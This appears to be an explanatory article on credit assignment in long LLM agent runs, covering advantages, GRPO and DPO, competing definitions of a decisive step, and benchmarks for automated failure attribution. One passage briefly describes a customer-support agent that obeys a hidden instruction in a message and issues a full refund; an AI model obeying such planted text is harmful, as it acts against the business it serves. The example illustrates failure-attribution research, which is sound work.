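# Locating decisive steps in long LLM agent trajectories and assigning credit to them

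## Why does one final reward say so little about the steps of a run?

A large language model (LLM) agent works on a task by taking actions, such as searching files, running commands, editing code or browsing the web, and uses the results to choose its next action. It may take dozens or hundreds of these steps before anyone learns whether it succeeded, and the result is usually a single score for the whole attempt. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to that result. Developers want to know this so they can find the mistake in a failed attempt and train the model to make it less often.

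Marvin Minsky described this problem in 1961 in *Steps toward Artificial Intelligence*. His examples included board games and programming. A chess game ends in a win or a loss, but it involves many decisions, and the result does not show how to divide the credit among them.

### The agent loop

Most agents run the same loop. The model receives the task and writes a response, which normally contains some reasoning and a tool call, a request to do something outside the model, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the tool's output, called the observation, to the text. The model then writes its next response based on the task and the history. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a coding agent of this kind with eight basic tools: three to read, write and edit files, three to list and search them,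 one to fetch web pages and one to run shell commands. When a call fails, the error message becomes the next observation. When the history grows too long for the model, the software shortens old tool outputs to stubs or summaries, so the model's input does not always include the full record of what it has done.

A step, which many papers call a turn, is one model response and the tool's reply to it. A run, or trajectory, is the sequence of steps from the task to the final result. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a form that is now fairly standard. At step *t* the agent is in state *s*ₜ, which consists of the task and the history so far. The model produces a thinking trace and an action *a*ₜ, and the environment returns an observation *o*ₜ. In the last step the model gives an answer instead of calling a tool, and the run receives a final reward *R* of 1 for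 success or 0 for failure.

The final reward often depends only on the end product. In Desai, Hu and colleagues' *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, the verifier scores the files and programs the agent leaves behind, not the commands and reasoning that led to them. The reward therefore reflects the steps only through their effect on those files and programs.

Consider a coding agent that has a 0.40 chance of fixing a certain bug. One of its failed runs has eight steps:

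1. It reads the issue, the written report of the bug.
2. It searches the code for the function that the issue mentions, and finds two files with nearly the same name.
3. It opens the wrong one.
4. It reads that file through.
5. It edits the file.
6. It runs a narrow test, which passes, and takes the pass as confirmation.
7. It skips the full test suite and writes up the change.
8. It submits.

The bug is still there, and the reward is 0. Opening the wrong file looks like the origin of the trouble, but the agent also skipped the full test suite, which would have exposed the mistake in time for another attempt. Which of the two is the decisive step depends on which of several competing definitions is used. The reward can't settle this, since it would also have been 0 if the agent had opened the right file and botched the edit.

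### Values and advantages

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding what it does, has exact terms for how good a step was. The policy, written π, is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, π(*a* | *s*). The state value *V*(*s*) is the average final reward that the policy would collect if it carried on from state *s* many times over. With a reward of 0 or 1 this is just the chance of success, so *V* is 0.40 at the start of the coding task. The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average final reward when the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. The difference is the advantage:

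*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. It picks the first 75% of the time and then succeeds in 60% of cases; it picks the second 25% of the time and then succeeds in 20%. The state value *V* is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50. Subtracting *V* from each success rate gives the first action an advantage of +0.10 and the second an advantage of −0.30. Both advantages depend on the agent's policy. If training taught the agent always to pick the first action, *V* would rise to 0.60 and that action's advantage would drop to zero, even though its success rate would still be 60%.

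The definitions also show how much a final reward pins down. The chance of success moves at every step, for two reasons: the agent's action was better or worse than its usual choice (the advantage), and the environment's reply was more or less fortunate than one could expect after that action (luck). Add up all these movements from the first state to the end of the run, where the value is simply the reward itself, and the values in between cancel out:

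*R* − *V*(*s*₁) = the sum of all steps' advantages + the sum of all the luck

For the failed run the left side is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40, which gives one equation with at least eight unknowns. The equation holds if step 3 alone contributed −0.40, if each of the eight steps contributed −0.05, or if a search contributed +0.20 and a later edit contributed −0.60. Nobody can tell which of these happened from the reward of one run, however carefully the verifier measured it.

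### From advantages to training

A policy gradient method changes the model's parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. If *J* stands for the average final reward, the direction of improvement is

∇*J* = the average over runs of Σₜ *A*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) · ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

where ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is the parameter change that most quickly raises the log-probability of the action the agent took. The true advantages are unknown, and training methods differ mainly in what they put in their place. The oldest and simplest, REINFORCE, multiplies every action by the reward of the whole run. Subtracting a baseline such as the average reward makes the updates less noisy, but, as Zhang (2026) notes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, it still treats every action of the run alike.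 Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard method for training chatbots on human preferences, adds a second network, the critic, which learns to estimate *V* and so yields a separate advantage for each token (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model writes). Critics of this size are hard to train well, since they have to read thousands of tokens and return one reliable number.

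Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes how much computation the change saves. For each task the policy produces a group of runs, and the average reward of the group stands in for *V*. The advantage of run *i* is

*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

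and many descriptions, Zhang's among them, leave out the division. Suppose the coding agent makes eight runs at its bug and three succeed. The mean is 0.375, so before any scaling each failed run gets 0 − 0.375 = −0.375 and each successful one 1 − 0.375 = +0.625. With the division the figures become about −0.77 and +1.29.

The −0.375 is a reasonable estimate of the run's total shortfall, which is −0.40 in the equation above. GRPO then gives this total to every step, so a sensible step like reading the issue gets −0.375, and so does opening the wrong file. Yin and colleagues describe the method as applying the same advantage to every token the model wrote, which excludes the tools' replies. A step therefore counts in the update roughly according to its length. Opening a file may take twenty tokens and an edit several hundred, so the edit gets far more of the penalty than the decision to open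 the wrong file.

Uniform credit works on average, which is why people use it. If all eight runs begin with the same identically worded step, reading the issue, that step collects five penalties of −0.375 and three rewards of +0.625, which sum to zero (leaving aside adjustments for run length). A step that occurs only in failed runs has nothing to offset its penalties. With enough runs, uniform credit therefore separates useful actions from harmful ones. But all eight runs share an identical state only at the first step. After that the histories diverge and the same situation seldom recurs, so the cancelling has to happen across many tasks and many updates.

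Some groups provide no training signal because every run in them has the same reward, which makes every advantage zero. In a group of eight, all the runs fail less than 2% of the time when the success rate is 0.40, but about two-thirds of the time when it is 0.05. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with related methods, because GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt. For long agent runs, each extra sample takes a lot of compute.

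GRPO was introduced in a much easier setting than long agent runs. *DeepSeekMath* trained on single written solutions of at most 1,024 tokens and sampled 64 of them for each question. Even there, a variant that used a process reward model to score each step of a solution did better than uniform credit on two mathematics benchmarks.

Another common method avoids rewards altogether. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt *x*, a preferred one *y*⁺ and a rejected one *y*⁻. It minimises

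loss = −log σ( β · log (π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺ | *x*)) − β · log (π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻ | *x*)) )

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred response rises relative to that of the rejected one.

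Researchers disagree about whether DPO assigns credit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call it myopic in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*. They argue that it can learn which of two search queries looks better at a given point, but that it cannot trace a failure at the end of a run back to an early search, and that it compares pieces of text without reference to what the tools returned. Zhang cites a later result by Rafailov and colleagues that a model trained with DPO implicitly contains a *Q* value for every token. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the mathematical result concerns a single written response, where each new state is just the old text plus one more token. In an agent's run, the tools' replies come in between, and the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words don't account for them. If the pairs consist of whole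 runs, one label covers all the steps of each run, so the difficulty is the same as with a single reward.

### How long runs are

Eight steps is short by current standards, but some runs are shorter. *SHERLOC* (2026), a system that locates faulty code but doesn't repair it, takes 4.7 steps on average, and each additional step adds about 7,000 tokens. Complete repairs take longer. On SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from public software projects, Fan and colleagues found median runs of 39 to 42 steps for one model and 70 to 74 for another. Zhang gives 10 to over 100 steps as the usual range for agents and cites one set-up on SWE-bench with about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens per run.

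Some runs are far longer. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), which tests coding agents in sessions where a user keeps giving feedback, includes a run in which the agent took over 1,000 steps and the user sent 27 messages. Desai and colleagues recorded an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt on *SWE-Marathon*, and 877 million in the longest. These totals include the input to every model call, including cached text from earlier calls, so the same history is counted repeatedly and the agents wrote only a fraction of the total. The tasks are still long, and experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours for each. No agent in the June 2026 study solved as many as 30% of them.

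Human working time is also the unit of the best-known measure of how far agents have come. The evaluation organisation METR reports a "time horizon" for each model. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured in the time a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and estimates that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These hours do not translate directly into steps, because the horizon measures how hard a task is rather than how long an agent runs, and agents usually finish much faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions. But a single final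 reward of 0 or 1 now often has to sum up more than a day's worth of skilled human work.

A verdict of success or failure carries at most one bit of information. Singling out one step among eight equally likely candidates takes three bits, and one among 64 takes six. Other runs of the same task supply more bits, but longer runs are also noisier. Zhang argues that the variance of the policy gradient rises in proportion to the number of steps, so with 100 steps the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower than in a single-response task. This factor comes from a scaling argument rather than a measurement, so it shouldn't be trusted as an exact number. If it is even roughly right, the number of runs needed for a clear signal grows about as fast as the length of the runs, and the total number of steps to be sampled grows faster still. Experiments that Zhang reviews give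 some support for this. In one study, a standard PPO set-up with one reward per run failed to learn a good policy for tasks of many steps. In another, the agents drifted into repeating themselves, which the researchers named the "echo trap".

### Older remedies, and what tools change

Reinforcement learning had several methods for this problem before it was used to train language models. Temporal difference learning estimates *V* at successive states and credits each step with the change in *V*. Return decomposition trains a model to predict the final reward from the run so far, and credits each step with the change it makes to the prediction. Hindsight methods estimate how much more likely an earlier action becomes once the outcome is known. Counterfactual baselines compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at a given step.

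All four have been adapted for LLM agents, but they are harder to apply there. When a model writes out a proof, the state is practically the text itself, so a researcher can test how good line 12 was by feeding the first 12 lines back in and sampling new endings. When an agent uses tools, the text is only part of the state. A coding agent's chance of success also depends on installed packages, leftover files and running processes, most of which never appear in the log. Zhang proves that this can make it impossible to judge an action from logged text, however much of it there is, because two worlds can produce identical logs and identical rewards even though the same action raises the chance of success in one and lowers it in the other.

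Environments also change on their own. A search engine reorders its results, a website blocks the agent, or a price moves. The same action then gets a different response the second time, which adds to the luck in the equation above and makes it hard to return to an earlier point and try something else. Even exact copies of a run, started from what looks like the same state, can end differently, and Zhang recommends measuring this variation before drawing conclusions from a difference between two actions.

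The steps of an agent run are also harder to compare with each other than the lines of a proof, which are at least the same kind of thing. A search query, a 300-line edit, a note to memory and a decision to stop are all actions, but they differ in length, in the resources they use and in how soon their effects appear. A method that splits credit evenly by token or by step therefore sets how much a search counts relative to an edit, usually without anyone having chosen that weighting deliberately.

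The most common concern in the literature is that nobody can check the intermediate steps. Zhang coded 42 papers on credit assignment by the difficulties their methods try to address, and 32 address this one, more than any other. This count reflects where researchers put their effort, which may not match how often the difficulty arises in practice. A checker can often verify a line of algebra on its own, but nobody can judge whether opening a file was correct until they know where the bug is, which is what the agent was trying to find out. Partial checks exist, but they can mislead. The coding agent ran a test at step 6, and it passed because it didn't run the broken code.

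## What makes a step decisive?

Roughly, a step is decisive if the run would have ended differently had the agent acted differently there. Researchers agree on this, but not on what the agent should have done instead or how the run would then have continued. Several steps can also pass the same test, and papers differ in which of them they call decisive. In the failed coding run, the decisive step is 3, 6 or 8, depending on the definition used.

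Comparing them requires the agent's chance of success at each point. Suppose someone could restart the agent many thousands of times before every step and count how often it fixed the bug:

| Step | What the agent did | Chance before | Chance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the issue | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | Searched, found two similar file names | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | Opened the wrong file | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
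| 4 | Read it through | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | Edited it | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 6 | Ran a narrow test, took the pass as confirmation | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| 7 | Skipped the full test suite, wrote up the change | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 8 | Submitted | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

Opening the wrong file causes a drop of only 0.10 because the agent often detects the mistake and goes back. Step 6 causes a larger drop because an agent seldom checks its work again once it has treated the task as finished.

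If the tools are deterministic, so that the same command in the same state always gets the same reply, each number in the last column is the step's advantage. The action then settles what the next state will be, so *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the same number as *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁), and

*A*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

The eight advantages add up to 0 + 0 − 0.10 + 0 − 0.05 − 0.20 + 0 − 0.05 = −0.40, which is the run's whole shortfall, so luck contributed nothing. Pan and Schölkopf (2024) prove in *Skill or Luck?* that luck contributes nothing to any run in a deterministic environment, even if another policy produced the run.

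### The earliest correctable error

Several papers on failure attribution build on a definition by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced the Who&When benchmark of failed multi-agent runs. They call a mistake a decisive error if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and where several mistakes qualify they take the earliest. Write τ for the failed run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ for the same run with a correct action at step *t* and nothing changed before it. Then

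decisive step = min { *t* : *R*(τ) = 0 and *R*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }

In the coding run this is step 3, because the agent made no mistake before it opened the wrong file.

Which step counts as decisive depends heavily on what is assumed to happen after the correction. Zhang and colleagues let the later actions be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", which is a generous assumption. An agent that did everything right from step 4 onward would have recovered from the wrong file anyway, and one that did everything right from step 7 onward would have run the full test suite and found the bug. Under this assumption, correcting almost any mistake before the submission makes the run succeed, so step 3 counts as decisive mainly because it comes first.

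*Who Broke the System?* (2026) has a stricter variant, which replaces the actual action with the ideal one and then lets the same agents continue under their usual policies. But language models choose their actions partly at random, so a single re-simulation can succeed or fail by chance. If opening the right file raises the coding agent's chance of success to 0.50, step 3 would look decisive in half of the re-simulations. Even step 1, where the agent did nothing wrong, would look decisive in 40% of them, only because the agent gets a second attempt at everything that follows.

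*ReCast* (2026), which uses the same earliest-error rule, points out that the steps this rule leaves unmarked may still contain errors. An early mistake may also be harmless. *AgentRx* (2026) describes a run in which the Who&When annotators blamed step 3, where a browsing agent could not reliably open the documents it needed. The agent later recovered, so the problem at step 3 didn't cause the failure.

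*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a separate term, the origin, for the earliest step at which the state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. The origin can come before the decisive step. If the coding agent's search had used an outdated index and listed a file that no longer mattered, the origin would be step 2, but the agent's first correctable error would still be step 3.

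### The point of no return

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the moment at which the failure became inevitable:

decisive step = min { *t* : every feasible continuation after step *t* ends with *R* = 0 }

By this formula, the coding run was lost at step 8, when the agent submitted, because until then it could still have run the full test suite. Taken literally, the formula will often select the end of a run, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any next action, including one that suddenly reverses an earlier decision.

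In words, Chen and colleagues describe a looser rule. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses the error two steps later, the decisive step is the second agent's miss, since the run was recoverable until then. In the coding run, an annotator could reasonably use this rule to choose step 7, where the agent skipped its last proper check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) combines both ideas. It defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which the error entered the run or someone responsible for stopping it irretrievably missed the chance. Its example is a planner that selects an obsolete interface, a coding agent that implements it faithfully and a verifier that reports an integration failure. Success probabilities alone can't determine which of them was at fault, because that depends on what information each received and what each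 was supposed to check.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, approaches the point of no return from the other side, by asking when the agent could last have saved the run by deciding again. The method goes back to a step, draws a new action from the same policy, lets the agent continue, and repeats this many times. The effect of step *t* is the resulting chance of success minus the actual result, *V*(*s*ₜ) − *R*. For the coding run these effects are 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05. The harmless first step has as large an effect as opening the wrong file, because deciding again at step 1 also means deciding again at every later step. The size of the effect therefore can't locate the cause, and Shah uses the last step that still has one:

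decisive step = max { *t* : the confidence interval of *V*(*s*ₜ) − *R* excludes 0 }

With exact probabilities, the rule selects step 8. In practice, the result depends on the number of restarts. Restarting the agent twenty times before step 7 or step 8 would produce about one success, too few for a bootstrap interval (the kind Shah uses) to exclude zero, so the rule would usually select step 6. With two hundred restarts, it would usually select step 8.

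This is a problem because Shah wants to separate the step where the agent decides on an action from the step where it carries the action out. In the paper's example, a customer-support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It decides to comply, and one step later it calls the refund tool. Blaming the tool call would miss the decision. But if the agent has even a small chance of changing its mind just before the call, enough restarts will detect that chance, and the rule will select the call instead of the decision.

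### Steps where another action would have worked

For Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, a critical step is one where some other action demonstrably turns failure into success:

step *t* is critical if there is an action *a*′ such that the agent, after *a*′ in state *s*ₜ, finishes with *R* = 1

A stronger model proposes the alternative actions, and the agent itself continues from there. The formula doesn't select the earliest or latest critical step, so one run can have several. In the coding run, step 3 qualifies if opening the right file instead leads to a successful finish, and step 6 qualifies if running the full suite instead does. Steps 7 and 8 also qualify if the agent runs the suite there instead and then repairs the code.

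One successful branch shows that the run could still be saved, but not that the new action was better than the original. Suppose five branches start at step 1, each with the agent's ordinary 0.40 chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, even though nothing was wrong with the original action. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by testing only steps where a judge scores the agent's action low and an alternative high, so whether a step counts as critical depends partly on the judge.

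### The largest loss

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the decisive step by the chance of success itself. Let *V*(*h*ₜ) be the probability that the agent succeeds when it resumes after step *t* with the remaining part of its step budget. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop:

Δₜ = *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ), decisive step = the *t* with the largest Δₜ

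In the coding run this is step 6, with a drop of 0.20. Dividing each drop by the initial 0.40 gives each step's share of the loss: 25% for step 3, 12.5% for step 5, 50% for step 6 and 12.5% for step 8. A step that raises the agent's chances has a negative share. The shares of a failed run always sum to 100%.

In one real run from the study, on a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the largest drop in success rate came at step 6, when an ordinary file search led the agent to focus on the wrong class. Of the 32 continuations started just before that step, 9 succeeded, while none of the 32 started just after it succeeded.

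Shen and colleagues also define an onset, which is the first statistically significant drop. Their point of no return allows some tolerance. It is the first step after which the upper confidence bound on the chance of success stays at or below 0.15. Given enough continuations, the onset of the coding run is step 3 and its point of no return is step 6. The strict formula in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* put the point of no return at step 8, so the tolerance alone moves it two steps earlier.

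Often no single step accounts for most of the loss. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if the largest drop makes up at least half of the total drop, and erosion otherwise. The coding run barely qualifies as a cliff, since its largest drop is exactly half of the total. Of the 47 failed runs they measured for their main agent, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares explanations of failures and similarly argues that several steps can each be a reasonable answer. A definition that always returns one step is therefore too precise for many runs.

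### Errors and contributions

Whether a step is a mistake doesn't determine how much it lowers the chance of success. Skipping the full test suite at step 7 is the clearest mistake in the coding run, but its advantage is zero, because an advantage compares an action with what the policy usually does in that state, and this agent almost always skips the suite once the narrow test has passed. The blame for a habitual mistake therefore falls on whatever brought the agent to the state where it makes that mistake. Step 6 lowers the chance of success a great deal, even though running a quick test is good practice, because of the conclusion the agent drew from the test.

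*FALAT* (2026), a system that searches logs for the cause of a failure, distinguishes these cases by sorting steps into four roles. A root cause introduces the decisive error, a propagating step carries an earlier error forward, a symptom only reflects an earlier error, and a contributing step is itself wrong but not enough to explain the failure. In the coding run, step 3 could be the root cause, step 5 a propagating step, and step 7 a contributing step. A failing test at step 6 would have been a symptom.

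The same distinction matters in training. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that the reward for a step should measure progress, the change in the chance of success, rather than correctness. A model solving a hard mathematics problem may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds an approach that works. The paper also separates progress from how promising the situation already was. In one example, an action lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weak one. A method that ranks actions by the resulting chance of success keeps the harmful action and discards the helpful one.

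### Choice, luck and missing information

When the tools' replies can vary, luck enters the sum again. Pan and Schökopf treat the environment as a second player, nature, whose moves have advantages of their own:

luck at step *t* = *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − the average of *V* over all the replies that could have followed

The paper illustrates this with two people who buy lottery tickets. Their choices of numbers were equally good in expectation, and the difference in their outcomes came from the draw.

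Now suppose the coding agent's search tool lists the two similar files in random order, and the agent always opens the first one. Its chance of success is 0.50 if the right file is listed first and 0.30 if the wrong one is, which averages to the 0.40 it had before the search. Listing the wrong file first therefore lowers the chance of success by 0.10 at step 2. Opening that file at step 3 has an advantage of zero, because the agent always opens the first file. The log of this run would be identical to the original one, but the loss now comes from the tool's reply instead of the agent's choice.

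The drops in *V* that Shen and colleagues measure mix the effect of the agent's choice with luck, because *V*(*h*ₜ) already includes the tool's reply to step *t*. A drop equals the step's advantage with the sign reversed only in a deterministic environment. Some annotation rules go further and attribute the luck to the agent. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which examines failed search agents, never labels a tool's output as the critical step. If the decisive evidence appears in that output, it labels either the message that made the call or a later message that accepted, ignored or misused the result.

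Missing information is harder to deal with. If the issue named the folder that contained the faulty function, opening the other file was a bad choice. If nothing the agent had seen distinguished the two files, the choice was a guess, and opening one of them was a reasonable way to find out more. Zhang's survey distinguishes decision errors, where the agent knew enough and chose badly, from information gaps that no available action could have closed and from sensible exploration that didn't help. According to Zhang, most methods don't make this distinction. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tries to by instructing its judge to favour the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but still introduced the error.

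Restarting the agent doesn't remove the difficulty. The bug is already in one file when the agent chooses, so restarts will always show that opening the other file lowers its chances, even if the agent guessed blindly. Similarly, if a lottery's winning numbers were sealed in an envelope before people bought tickets, replaying a purchase with different numbers would give the winning choice a huge advantage, although no buyer could have known it was better.

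In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 40 of 95 failed runs began with a decision, and the other 55 began with some other kind of event.

### A general form of credit

The definitions differ mainly in two things: the action they compare with the actual one, and the way the run continues afterwards. Zhang makes both explicit in a general contrast. For an actual action *a* at some step,

Δ(*q*; ρ) = E[ *R*(run with *a*) − *R*(run with *a*′) | same restored state, *a*′ drawn from *q*, continuation ρ ]

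Here E is the average over many runs, and *q* is the reference, a declared choice of actions to compare with. ρ covers everything that happens afterwards: which policy continues, how many steps it may take, how the result is scored and how randomness is handled. If *q* is the agent's own policy and the same agent continues, the contrast is the ordinary advantage. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes credit similarly, as a comparison of the possible actions' success probabilities under a stated continuation policy.

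Changing either *q* or ρ changes the quantity. For step 3 of the coding run, with invented but plausible numbers:

| Compared with | Who continues | Chance with the wrong file | Chance with the reference | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's usual mix of actions | The agent | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Opening the right file | The agent | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Giving up at once | The agent | 0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
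| Opening the right file | An expert | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Opening the right file | A very weak model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five numbers are correct, but they measure different things, and even the sign depends on the reference. Step 7 has an ordinary advantage of zero, but its contrast with a policy of running the full suite, which might succeed 35% of the time from there, is 0.05 − 0.35 = −0.30. Zhang uses the term "bifurcation point" for a state where the choice of action matters unusually much. Step 7 may be one, but the agent's own advantages will hardly show it if the agent always takes the same branch.

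Setlur and colleagues argue that a continuation policy can help distinguish a good step from a bad one only if it succeeds more often after one than after the other. As the last two rows of the table illustrate, a very capable model can finish the task after either step and a very weak model can finish it after neither, so neither model's success rate distinguishes the steps.

Which step is decisive also depends on the step budget given to the continuation. When Shen and colleagues restarted ten runs with the full budget of 100 steps instead of the number that remained, the decisive step stayed within three steps of its old position in only six of them. With a weaker agent, which often ran out of steps, it moved later in all ten. Part of the apparent harm of a late action came from having too few steps left to repair it.

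### When evidence can identify the contrast

Zhang's survey contains two propositions about whether such a contrast can be measured. The positive one covers experiments in which a researcher samples situations and actions from a declared distribution, restores the same state before each of the two actions, and lets both branches continue under the same policy, step limit, scoring and treatment of randomness. If both actions are also possible in that state and mean the same thing each time, the average difference between the paired results is an unbiased estimate of the contrast.

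Each branch's average result is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward after its action, so the difference between two branches' averages is an unbiased estimate of the difference in expected reward. This holds whether the branches share their random events or draw them separately, which affects only how noisy the estimate is. In the comparison of the two files, a single pair with separate draws is almost useless because each result is either 0 or 1. A hundred such pairs would estimate the contrast of −0.20 to within about 0.13.

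"The same state" must include the parts that never appear in the log. When the comparison uses logged runs and no state was restored, matching the states is not enough. The agent's choice of action must also be unrelated to any hidden factor that affects the result (exchangeability), and both actions must occur in the matched states (positivity).

The negative proposition is the proof, mentioned earlier, that logged text can leave even the sign of an action's credit unknown. In its example, an agent works equally often on two types of machine, A and B. The agent sees a setup message identifying the type, but the log omits that message. The agent uses command 1 on type A and command 0 on type B, and every run succeeds. The log therefore shows the same history every time, followed by command 1 in half of the runs and command 0 in the other half, always with a reward of 1.

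What would have happened with the other command? The log is compatible with two different worlds:

| | Machine A, command 1 | Machine A, command 0 | Machine B, command 1 | Machine B, command 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the log? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Reward in the first world | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward in the second world | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first world, command 1 works on both types of machine and command 0 works only on type B. Average success is 1 with command 1 and ½ with command 0, so the contrast is +½. In the second world, command 0 works on both types and command 1 works only on type A, so the contrast is −½. The two worlds differ only in outcomes that the log never records, so no number of additional logged runs would tell them apart. Restoring one machine of each type and trying the command the agent didn't use on it would show which world is the real one.

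Zhang therefore treats scores from judges, critics and process reward models as predictions of this kind of credit, or stand-ins for it, until someone checks them against a suitable continuation or intervention. These scores can still help with debugging or training, but a plausible reading of the log doesn't by itself show that a different action would have changed the result.

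## Can a language model find the failing step by reading the log?

Reading the log takes the least work of any way to look for a decisive step, since nobody has to restore an earlier state or run the agent again, and a language model can do the reading. Zhang, Yin and colleagues made this a scored task in 2025 with Who&When, the benchmark for which they wrote the earliest-correctable-error definition. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents with different roles pass messages to one another. An algorithm assembled the teams of agents in one part of the benchmark, and people designed the teams in the other.

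Expert annotators read each log and recorded the agent at fault, the step of the mistake and the reason. They discussed uncertain cases until they agreed on one answer, so the published labels don't show which cases were uncertain.

The benchmark came with three methods for prompting a model to find the mistake in a log. "All at once" gives the model the whole log in one prompt and asks which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. "Step by step" shows the model the log up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on, each time asking whether the newest step contains the decisive mistake, and stops at the first yes. "Binary search" asks whether the mistake is in the first or second half of the log, then repeats the question on the half the model chose.

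For a log of 32 equally long steps, the first method makes one call and reads 32 steps of text. The second makes up to 32 calls and reads up to 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 steps. Binary search makes five calls and reads 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 62 steps, but it can't recover from choosing the wrong half. If a model picks the correct half 80% of the time, it picks correctly five times in a row only 33% of the time.

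In the original tests, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of the runs and the right step in 14.2%.

### Scores of newer models

Those numbers are out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models and some very small ones on Who&When logs. The logs average 9 steps for algorithm-built teams and 29 for human-designed teams.

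| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 4B (small) | 27.0% | 7.9% | 60.7% | 7.1% |

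The newer models find the exact step in about half of the short logs and a third of the long ones. The percentages fit a test set of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the ranking among these models means little. For example, Opus 4.8's 39.3% corresponds to 11 of the 28 long logs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 58%.

Agent accuracy can be misleading, as the last row shows. Gemma 4B almost never finds the failing step in a long log, yet it names the right agent more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A team has only a few agents, and one of them may take most of the turns, so a model can often name the right agent without identifying what went wrong.

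Other current models do worse. In the experiments for *ReCast*, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B found the failing step in 22% to 32% of the short logs and 3% to 21% of the long ones, depending on the model and how it read the log. A random guess was right for 16% of the short logs and 6% of the long ones.

### What the log leaves out

Some of the errors come from gaps in the logs. Who&When records each agent's output but omits its input, such as its instructions and the messages the system assembled for it. Chen and colleagues reviewed all 184 cases and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably identify the failing step from such a log.

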